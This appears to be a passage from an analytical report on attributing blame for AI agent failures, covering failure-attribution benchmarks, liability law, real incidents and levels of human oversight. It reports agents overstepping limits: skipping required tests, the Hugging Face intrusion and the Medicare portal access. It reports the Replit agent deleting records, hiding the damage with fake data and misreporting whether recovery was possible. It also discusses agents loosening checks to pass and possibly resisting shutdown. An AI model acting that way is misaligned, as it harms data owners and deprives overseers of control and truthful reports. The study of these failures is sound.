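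AC = steps with a complete chain / all relevant steps

ACD = total parties recovered / all relevant steps

The duplicate-accounts case has five relevant steps, if we treat the script as an operation and not as a party. The query, the writing of the script and the delegation each have a chain of two parties, from the first agent to the manager. The approval involves only the manager. The real run has a chain of three, from the sub-agent to the first agent to the manager.

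| What the log contains | Parties recovered (query, script, approval, delegation, run) | AC | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step and its parent | 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 5/5 = 1 | 10/5 = 2 |
| The same, but no parent for the run | 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 8/5 = 1.6 |
| Every step, but no parents | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Only the sub-agent's database call | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0/5 = 0 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

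Both measures have a weakness, which is that they count every step equally. In the second row, AC is still a high 0.8 even though the one broken chain belongs to the deletion, so a company should check its most dangerous steps separately. ACD also has no fixed maximum, so a value of 2 is perfect here but would be poor if every chain had six parties.

Tracing the emails requires a different kind of record, because their chain leads from the nightly job to whoever set it up and could be complete without including either agent. Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph when several components jointly produce an outcome. The graph has an arrow from one component to another if the first one's output influenced what the second did. The company could draw an arrow from the script to the nightly job only if it had recorded which version of the customer list the job read.

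Nian and colleagues report no AC or ACD value for any real system. Their evidence is less direct and comes from three tools they helped develop. The first scanned six open-source agent projects and produced 617 security findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. These findings are security weaknesses and do not measure missing chains.

The second tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so better records need not slow agents down much. Aegis records who made a call and in which session, but not the whole delegation chain behind it.

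The third tool plants a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, which can later show which agent wrote which part, even without a log. In tests with four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, its accuracy at naming agents was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Such a signal might show that the first agent wrote the deletion script, but it could not reveal the manager's click, which produced no text.

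### The Who&When benchmark

Even with a perfect log, someone has to decide which step caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models can identify that step. They gave teams of AI agents questions from two existing benchmarks and kept 184 runs that failed. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, one for each question. The other runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

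Three experts divided the logs among themselves and labelled each failure with the responsible agent, the step at which it went wrong and the reason. They marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's total, and discussed them until they agreed. They then checked one another's work. The whole process took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure.

The experts looked for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. When a run had more than one, they chose the earliest. In the duplicate-accounts case, suppose the mistake about the 40 accounts was in the query and a test run would have exposed it. Either correcting the query or doing the test would have saved the accounts, so the faulty query and the skipped test are both decisive errors. The query came first, so the benchmark's answer would be the first agent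 at step 1. A company that used this rule to decide what to repair might never look at the sub-agent's habit of skipping tests.

The benchmark scores a method separately on naming the agent and on naming the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the agent score is coarser because one agent may act many times. An investigator who blamed the script instead of the query would name the right agent but the wrong step.

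Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having GPT-4o find the mistake in a log. GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. A fourth method used the first to choose an agent and the second to search that agent's steps. The table gives the results for Magentic-One's failures.

| Method | Tokens used | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
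|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| Repeated halving | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| One step at a time | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Whole log, then one step at a time | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

Reading the whole log at once helped the model choose the agent but not the step. On the shorter logs from the other teams, this method found the step less often than a random choice would have. The methods were more useful across many failures, where all three basic methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the Magentic-One agent that made decisive errors most often. A company could therefore use such a method to learn which of its agents fails most often, even if it could not trust the answer for a single night.

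### Methods that improved on it

Later methods mostly try to work out how an error spreads. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts where the failure became visible and traces the information used there back through earlier steps. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. A model then judges whether repairing each of up to four candidate steps would have made the run succeed. The paper compares EMFA's step accuracy with that of earlier methods.

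| Method | Approach | Magentic-One | Other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | A model judges the log | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| AgenTracer | A model trained on labelled failures judges the log | 20.7% | 37.3% |
| SDBL | A model narrows the search, then picks a step | 27.8% | 39.7% |
| GraphTracer | A trained model uses links between steps | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| CHIEF | A model ranks errors in a causal graph | 29.3% | 45.6% |
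| EMFA | A model traces how errors spread | 32.8% | 50.0% |

Some of these figures come from the methods' original papers, so the conditions were not identical. EMFA also did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o, which suggests that its instructions may suit GPT-4o better than other models.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step-level score on the whole benchmark in these comparisons, 52.7%. Its method named the right agent in 72.3% of cases. EMFA's two step-level scores combine to about 45%, though it used a different model.

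DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier steps. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and asks a model to choose the one that caused the failure. In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. The retrieved table was correct, but at step 16 an agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. DeFA chose step 16, as the experts had.

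When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidates but removed the links between steps from the final judgement, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The correct step was among the candidates 83.2% of the time, so DeFA failed more often in the final choice than in the search.

Long runs remain difficult. DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps, and a single request to a programming agent can lead to hundreds of tool calls. DeFA scores 71.7% if an answer within three steps counts as correct. Reading the whole log at once comes close, at 68.5%, but this is less impressive than it looks because most of the benchmark's runs have ten steps or fewer.

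An imperfect diagnosis can still help. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's findings to revise the written instructions that agents followed on spreadsheet tasks. The agents then solved 6 to 15 percentage points more of the test tasks than they did with instructions revised using the usual diagnosis.

Methods score much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gave them evidence that the inserted error caused the failure, while the labels in the original benchmark depend on experts' judgement of what would have happened. On a sample of 300 text runs, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for reading the whole log at once. Real failures don't usually involve exactly one inserted error, so the original benchmark is probably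 a better guide to what a company can expect.

### Judging, replaying and dividing credit

All the methods in the last table use a model to judge the log, which takes less compute than any other approach. DeFA made about nine model calls per failure. *StepFinder* (2026) reduces compute further by using a language model only to turn each step's text into numbers. A smaller program then uses those numbers to calculate how abnormal the step is. *CoLFA* (2026) reports using 66% to 90% fewer tokens than the most accurate competing method in each of its tests, with slightly higher accuracy. But a model that reads a log can only estimate what would have happened if a step had been different.

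An engineer can test that estimate by restoring everything to how it was before a step, correcting the step and letting the agents continue. For the duplicate accounts, this would require a copy of the database as it was at 4:00 p.m. and a mail server that doesn't deliver anything. Replaying takes a lot of computation because the agents have to redo the work that follows the corrected step. Replaying a 100-step run 20 times from each of its steps would take about 100,000 steps.

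One successful replay is also weak evidence that a correction worked. If the sub-agent skips the test in 10% of runs, an unchanged replay from the first agent's instruction would save the 40 accounts nine times out of ten. The engineer therefore has to compare how often the run fails with and without the correction.

AgenTracer does much of this work in advance. Its developers labeled failures by replaying runs and inserting errors, then trained a model on them. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) puts the training set at 2,500 failures. To diagnose a new failure, the trained model only has to read the log.

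The Shapley value, used earlier to divide an effect between agents, can also divide a failure between several mistakes, which judging and replaying do not do. Suppose the accounts are lost only if the query is wrong and the sub-agent also skips the test. Whichever mistake comes second adds the whole loss, and each comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/2. The degree of responsibility explained earlier is 1 for each mistake.

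Each step added to a Shapley value calculation doubles the number of combinations to test, and each combination may need several replays. The method therefore suits investigations that have already narrowed the search to a few steps.

### When no single step is decisive

The benchmark's definition works well when a run contains one serious mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that several agents often made mistakes in the same run, and that choosing the most serious mistake could be subjective. Three versions of the duplicate-accounts case show what can go wrong.

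In the original version, the loss required both the faulty query and the skipped test, so each is decisive. The rule of choosing the earliest decisive mistake selects the query, but coming first does not make it more of a cause than the skipped test.

Now suppose that the sub-agent adds a second list to the script, and that both lists wrongly include the same 40 accounts. Correcting only one list would not save them. If the rest of the run continues as before, neither mistake is decisive, so the benchmark has no answer. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition avoids this by also adjusting later actions "to ensure correctness", so correcting the first list also corrects the second. But read literally, the definition would make even a harmless early slip decisive, because correcting it would also correct every later mistake.

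In the third version, two agents divide the work. One moves each customer's order history to the oldest account, while the other keeps the newest account and deletes the rest. The order histories are lost, although either method would have worked if both agents had used it. If neither could see what the other was doing, there is no mistake to label. Chu's observation that authorised actions can combine to cause harm therefore applies to honest work as well as to attacks.

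| Cause of the loss | Would changing one step prevent it? | Decisive errors | Shapley share of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mistakes, both needed | Yes, either one | Both | 1/2 |
| Two mistakes, each enough | No | None | 1/2 |
| Two sound methods that clash | Yes, either one | None, since neither is a mistake | 1/2 |

The Shapley value gives the same result in every row, although the second case needs two repairs and the others need one. An engineer would learn more from the smallest set of changes that prevents the failure. Finding that set takes more work, since a run with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps to consider.

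Some researchers have begun to look beyond single errors. Deng and colleagues mention EDGE, a method that looks for several kinds of error in one run. But the main benchmarks still score methods on naming one step, so their scores are little guide to how well a method would handle failures like these.

### What a correct trace settles

Suppose the log is complete and the engineers have correctly identified the query as the earliest decisive error. They then know how the 40 accounts got onto the list, that the sub-agent disobeyed an instruction, and that the manager approved the script before anyone tested it. If the log includes the prompts, they can also check what information each agent had.

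They still have to judge how carefully the first agent and the manager should have checked the script. A trace can show that the manager approved the script within four seconds, for example, but not how long a reasonable person would have taken.

The decisive error may not be the best thing to repair either. The engineers could improve the query, but a database rule against deleting a customer's last account would also stop similar mistakes by other agents. The missing rule is not a step in the log, so a method that can only choose among the steps cannot identify it.

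Who&When also limits responsibility to the AI agents, because every answer has to be one of them. By the night of the deletion, the manager had approved an untested script, an engineer had given the agents permission to delete records, and someone had built the nightly job without a check on mass closures. A method could score 100% on the benchmark without considering any of these people.

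## Which people and organisations answer for an agent's steps

The 40 customers need a person or an organisation that can give them both an explanation and compensation, because they can get neither from a step in a log.

### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

Suppose the manager had asked a junior employee to run the deletion script. The employee would know that they could lose a promotion or their job for skipping the test, and might run the test for that reason. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that this is part of what lets us trust people with authority. Institutions can investigate what someone did and limit what they may do later, and people know this before they act.

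DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It can make the simulation finish by loosening a check that would have revealed an error. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their career. If an agent does it, engineers can adjust the model, restrict its tools or shut it down, but the agent has no career to lose. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it, a mismatch that DeBardeleben calls "accountability asymmetry".

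The argument holds even if AI agents are at least as reliable as people, are conscious, and predict consequences well. The sub-agent could have predicted that an untested script might delete the wrong accounts and still run it, because predicting the harm would not give it anything of its own to protect.

DeBardeleben has no data on how much the prospect of consequences improves people's work, and he concedes that the pressure is often weak. The difference between a careless employee and a careless agent may therefore be smaller than he suggests, although even a weak deterrent works only on someone who has something to lose.

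### The case for giving agents legal duties or status

Companies are the best counterexample, because the law lets them own property, make contracts and pay damages even though they have no feelings and cannot go to prison. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. An agent with its own funds could compensate the 40 customers even if no human had been careless.

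Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving advanced AI systems rights to hold property, make contracts and sue, partly because a system with something to lose has more reason to cooperate with humans. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars suggest placing legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Developers would design agents to refuse illegal instructions, and a court could then judge the agent's own conduct, even if a company had to pay.

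Legal status would not by itself give an agent any money. The company in the example could assign its riskiest work to an agent with a tiny fund and leave injured customers with only a claim against that fund. Compulsory insurance would prevent this, but then the insurer and whoever paid the premiums would bear the cost. Car insurance already works that way, even though cars have no legal status.

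Deterrence is harder to arrange. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might care about their reputation or continued operation, but he doubts that most current ones have such lasting preferences. He also warns that an agent that strongly values its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. If the sub-agent feared losing its permission to delete records, it would have a reason to leave the 40 accounts out of its report.

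O'Keefe's proposal avoids that danger because it relies on the agent's design rather than on deterrence. It is a promising way to decide whether an agent behaved properly, but the customers would still need a person or organisation to compensate them.

### Existing law and the duplicate accounts

Four parties contributed to the agents' steps: the developer that trained the model, the tool provider that supplied the harness, the company that deployed the agents, and the manager who used them. Five legal tools could connect these parties to the harm, though the details vary by country.

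Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and damage resulting from that failure. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the wrongful deletion would cost $20,000 to put right and the chance of a faulty script was 5%, the expected loss was 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000, so a test that would have caught the fault was worth doing if it cost less than that. On these figures, the company was probably careless to let its agents delete records without enforcing the test. The developer might also be negligent if it gave no warning despite knowing that its model often skipped tests.

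However, the customers would have trouble suing for negligence. Courts in common-law countries often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss or for distress alone, and nobody in the example was injured. Customers with a contract might do better to sue the company for breaking it, since they would not usually have to prove carelessness.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. If the manager was careless in approving the script, the company is liable even if it trained the manager well. The rule does not readily cover the sub-agent's omission, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. Anat Lior, a legal scholar, has argued for extending the rule to AI by analogy. The customers could then claim without identifying a careless person, but the court would need a standard for careless conduct by software.

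Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and must answer to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If two human contractors had done the work, the first would have to answer to the company for the second's failure to test.

But a comment in the Restatement excludes computer programs from this legal sense of "agent" and calls them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the hand-over from the first agent to the sub-agent has no legal effect of its own, and the company answers for both as it would for the script. If the sub-agent instead belongs to an outside data-cleaning firm, the company could hold that firm to its contract, because the firm is a legal person.

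Under product liability law, the businesses that made the system can be liable even if the claimant doesn't prove they were careless. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. A claimant can sue the manufacturer of the whole product or of a defective component, so both the tool provider and the model developer could be defendants. If a defendant refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

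The directive protects only individuals, and only against certain kinds of damage. A customer who permanently lost family photographs stored in an account could claim for that loss. The company could not claim for its damaged customer list, because it used that data professionally. Ordinary distress over an email would not qualify either. In the United States, courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

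Under joint and several liability, the other defendants, rather than the injured party, bear the risk that one defendant cannot pay. Suppose the customers lose $10,000 and a court holds the company 60% responsible, the tool provider 30% and the developer 10%. The customers can collect the full $10,000 from the company, which must then recover $3,000 from the tool provider and $1,000 from the developer. If the tool provider is bankrupt, the customers still get their money. In California, however, each defendant pays only its own share of losses such as distress.

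| Legal tool | Most likely defendant | Who else it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company | A developer or tool provider that knew of a fault and gave no warning |
| Vicarious liability | The company, for the manager's carelessness | The manager remains personally liable |
| Agency law | The company, as the user of both agents | An outside firm that supplied the sub-agent |
| Product liability | The tool provider or the developer | The company, if it substantially modified the system |
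| Joint and several liability | Any party already liable for the same harm | Nobody, because it creates no new liability |

The company appears most often because it chose to deploy the agents, employed the manager and dealt with the customers. Another party may be better able to fix the model, but the company can usually recover some of its costs from a supplier if their contract allows it.

### Rules about AI systems

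In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's statement. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas the agents in the example changed a database.

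A California statute, AB 316, has since barred the same excuse. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The company in the example could not escape liability by arguing that the sub-agent skipped the test autonomously, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen this. That argument would be weak if the company's records showed sub-agents skipping the test in 10% of runs.

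The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must manage risks and design the system for logging and human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

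The company in the example would be both provider and deployer if it built its agent around another firm's model and put the agent into service under its own name. But removing duplicate accounts is unlikely to count as high-risk, so most of these duties would not apply. The Act also relies mainly on regulators and fines, so the customers would have to seek compensation under other laws.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary but deals with agents more directly. It recommends limiting an agent's risks before deployment, making humans "meaningfully accountable", adding technical controls and helping users act responsibly. Under the framework, organisations should divide responsibilities in advance, among their own teams and with outside developers and tool providers. They should also choose points at which a human must approve an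 action, and guard against people's tendency to trust a system too much once it has worked well.

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a table that lists each party as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. For the deletion, the table could list the sub-agent as "responsible", meaning only that it did the work, and a named person as accountable. The table would help only if it also included whoever maintained the nightly job.

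### Liability firebreaks and the moral crumple zone

In a long delegation chain, each party can blame the next. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where a party must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask for new authority. Firebreaks are among the stricter safeguards they want for irreversible tasks.

An AI agent cannot keep a promise to pay, so the organisation that runs it has to accept the liability. If one company ran both the first agent and the sub-agent, a firebreak between them would change little, because the company would be accepting liability from itself. If an outside firm ran the sub-agent, the company could use the firebreak to recover its losses from that firm. Customers could still sue the company, because a contract between two businesses does not take away a customer's rights.

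The nightly job was outside the delegation chain, so the contract would have to specify whether the firm also accepted liability for the 40 emails. A firm that knew nothing about the job could not estimate that risk and might prefer to stop and ask for approval. If every firm did this, the manager would receive many requests, each with little information.

The manager would then be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

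One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A light on the control panel had gone out when the system signalled a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. The manager in the example had a similar problem. If the approval request mentioned a test run, the manager could learn from it only what the first agent intended to order, not whether the sub-agent would comply. Disciplining the manager would give the customers someone to blame but leave the agents' permissions unchanged.

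Under a firebreak, accepting liability places the cost on an organisation that can change its system. Asking for authority is useful only when the human has information or judgement that the system lacks, enough time to use it and a real choice to refuse. The manager could have checked whether the 40 customers had other accounts, but only if the request had included the test's results. A sensible contract would keep the firm that asks for approval liable for anything important that its request omits. Otherwise, a firm could satisfy the firebreak by sending a manager a vague request and getting approval.

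### Who answered for the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. No human directed each step, but DeBardeleben points out that OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. He objects to the phrase "went rogue" because the available evidence suggests the system was still pursuing its assigned objective.

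According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes an August blog post in which the company warned that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". If someone harmed by the agents sued in California, AB 316 would prevent a defendant from relying only on the fact that no human directed the action.

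A public-interest law group sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. Its main argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It wants the court to stop the agents hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Pennsylvania's attorney general also joined a coalition that demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

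California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains his two claims. The first alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly, including by making misleading statements about safety and allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems. The second alleges a public nuisance, arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

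Both claims concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, so Bonta may not need to identify which of about 700 agents took the decisive step. He must still show that the company's own conduct was at fault. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. AB 316 still lets defendants contest foreseeability, which could become a central dispute.

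The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also requests an order to monitor agents and secure the test environments, which would probably affect the company's behaviour more.

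Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. When the state filed its suit, no court had decided whether OpenAI had broken California law. The complaint names no individual employee but lists 100 unidentified defendants whom the state may name later.

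### Who answered for the Medicare access

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November show how long it took anyone to answer for the incident. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

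| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency that runs the portal reads the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | About 92 |

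OpenAI accounts for most of the delay, including the 29 days between documenting the incident and sending the email, and the government accounts for the remaining nine days. So an agent's step can go unanswered for months even when the developer has a record of it, because someone has to read the record and tell the people affected.

OpenAI apologised in late September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Kwon told the committee in October that the access should not have happened and that OpenAI's response had been inadequate. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this let it report another improper access to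 the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. OpenAI also said it would support mandatory disclosure.

On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. One asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This is weaker than Infobae's report that Australia would make incident reports compulsory. The published text creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings, so the public cannot see how the review divided the fault between OpenAI and government agencies.

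OpenAI is not expected to face penalties in Australia for the access. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article describes the access as legal under current law, but the lack of an investigation does not establish that. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Australian incidents, so an American court may examine them first.

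The review recommended considering a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, it would apply to a company that develops an AI model if the model engages in harmful activity and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. That wording could cover OpenAI in a similar case but not the company with the duplicate accounts, which only deployed a model. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would examine the developer's precautions and would not have to find an employee who knew what the agent was doing.

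## Whether to oversee single steps, sequences or outcomes

A company that is accountable for its agents must decide what its people will check, and when. Huang separates three levels at which a person can authorise an agent's work. The person can approve a task, which sets the purpose and leaves the method open, an operation, which is a single command, or an outcome, such as a customer list on which every customer has exactly one account. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but, as Huang points out, does not specify at which level.

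### How acceptable steps add up

In 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit's programming agent to build a software prototype on top of a contacts database. Huang, relying on a Fortune report, writes that Lemkin put his key limits in capital letters and that the agent worked well enough for eight days. On the ninth day, it deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake user records, which hid the damage. When Lemkin asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent incorrectly said it could not.

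| Level | Duplicate accounts | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Remove the duplicates | Build a prototype |
| Operations | A query, a script, an instruction to a sub-agent, a run | Many commands, one of which deleted records |
| Outcome | 40 customers lose their only accounts and receive emails | Real records disappear and fake ones replace them |

In both cases a person authorised the task but nobody authorised the outcome. Huang attributes the Replit loss to many individually plausible operations that nobody challenged. This is only partly convincing, because Lemkin would hardly have approved a command to delete 1,206 records if the software had shown it to him, so a check on that one operation would have prevented the loss. Huang's description fits the duplicate accounts better, because a manager who wanted the duplicates gone could have looked at the query, the script and the run in turn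 and found nothing to object to.

Authorising only the task takes one decision, which the manager fully understands, but it hardly restricts what the agent does. Huang argues that an instruction without a specified outcome is closer to a licence than to a task. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating work only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise splitting the work until that is possible. For the duplicate accounts, the agent could first list suspected duplicates, which a person can check against other records. It could then delete the accounts on the approved list, and a program can check that it deleted exactly those.

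### Approving each step

A reviewer who approves each step sees the exact command before it runs and can stop it. The difficulty is that there are many commands to review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

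Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if repeated approval wears people out.

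An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only 6 that the check had allowed. Adding human review to the check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, though it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers had no work of their own to lose, so people may do better on their own projects. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas the deletion script looked like an ordinary way to do what the manager had asked.

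Many users themselves reduce the number of approval requests they receive. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without their approval each time. Most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command.

People can also watch the work and interrupt it. In Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, users who had completed about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. Anthropic argues that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action. That is reasonable for work that takes minutes, but a deletion script can finish before anyone has read the command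 that started it.

Step-by-step review also becomes less common as tasks get more complex. Of the tool calls made for Anthropic's customers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on the most complex.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Perhaps people look harder at plans because they review them less often and each decision matters more. But they may also reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the higher rate does not show that they catch more dangers. Approving a plan also does not ensure that the agent will follow it. The manager would probably have approved a plan to test the script before running it, and the sub-agent would still have skipped the test.

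### Judging the outcome

Tomašev and colleagues contrast monitoring the process, which means following an agent's intermediate states and methods, with monitoring the outcome, which can be as simple as recording whether the task succeeded. Monitoring the outcome takes fewer resources. It also catches failures that nobody foresaw, because it does not depend on how they happened.

Suppose that at 5:05 p.m., just after the deletion, a program had checked that every customer with an account that morning still had one. It would have found the 40 mistakes almost seven hours before the nightly job. The program would have needed its own way of telling customers apart, such as billing records. If it had used the first agent's query to decide which accounts belonged to the same person, it would have repeated the agent's mistake and reported success.

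The Replit case similarly shows that an outcome check has to read the database itself. A check that only counted records would have passed, because the agent created more than three times as many as it deleted. Lemkin's question about recovering the data was also a kind of outcome check, but it relied on the agent's answer.

Even a good outcome check comes too late for an email that has been sent or a trade that has been completed. Some reversible outcomes are harmful too. Huang describes a coding tool at Amazon that caused a 13-hour outage when it chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment. Checking the outcome would have revealed the problem immediately but would not have prevented it.

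### Rules over sequences

A third approach is to judge each step in light of the steps before it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent does nothing wrong by reading a confidential database or by emailing an outsider, but if it does the first and then the second, it may be leaking information, and checking either step alone would not reveal this.

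They write a rule as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P is the sequence of steps it has taken so far, and s* is its proposed next step. Σ is a record, shared across all the company's agents, of facts such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that s* would break the rule. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can later reproduce each decision.

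An ordinary permission check is a special case that considers only the agent and the type of operation, ignoring P and Σ. Instructions in a prompt make a bad step less likely but cannot block it, so they do not count as a case.

The shared record matters when a violation involves two agents. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, a bank must keep its advisers' confidential information from its traders. An adviser's agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates some work to a trader's agent. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, and only a record of both agents' actions shows that confidential information may have reached the trader's agent.

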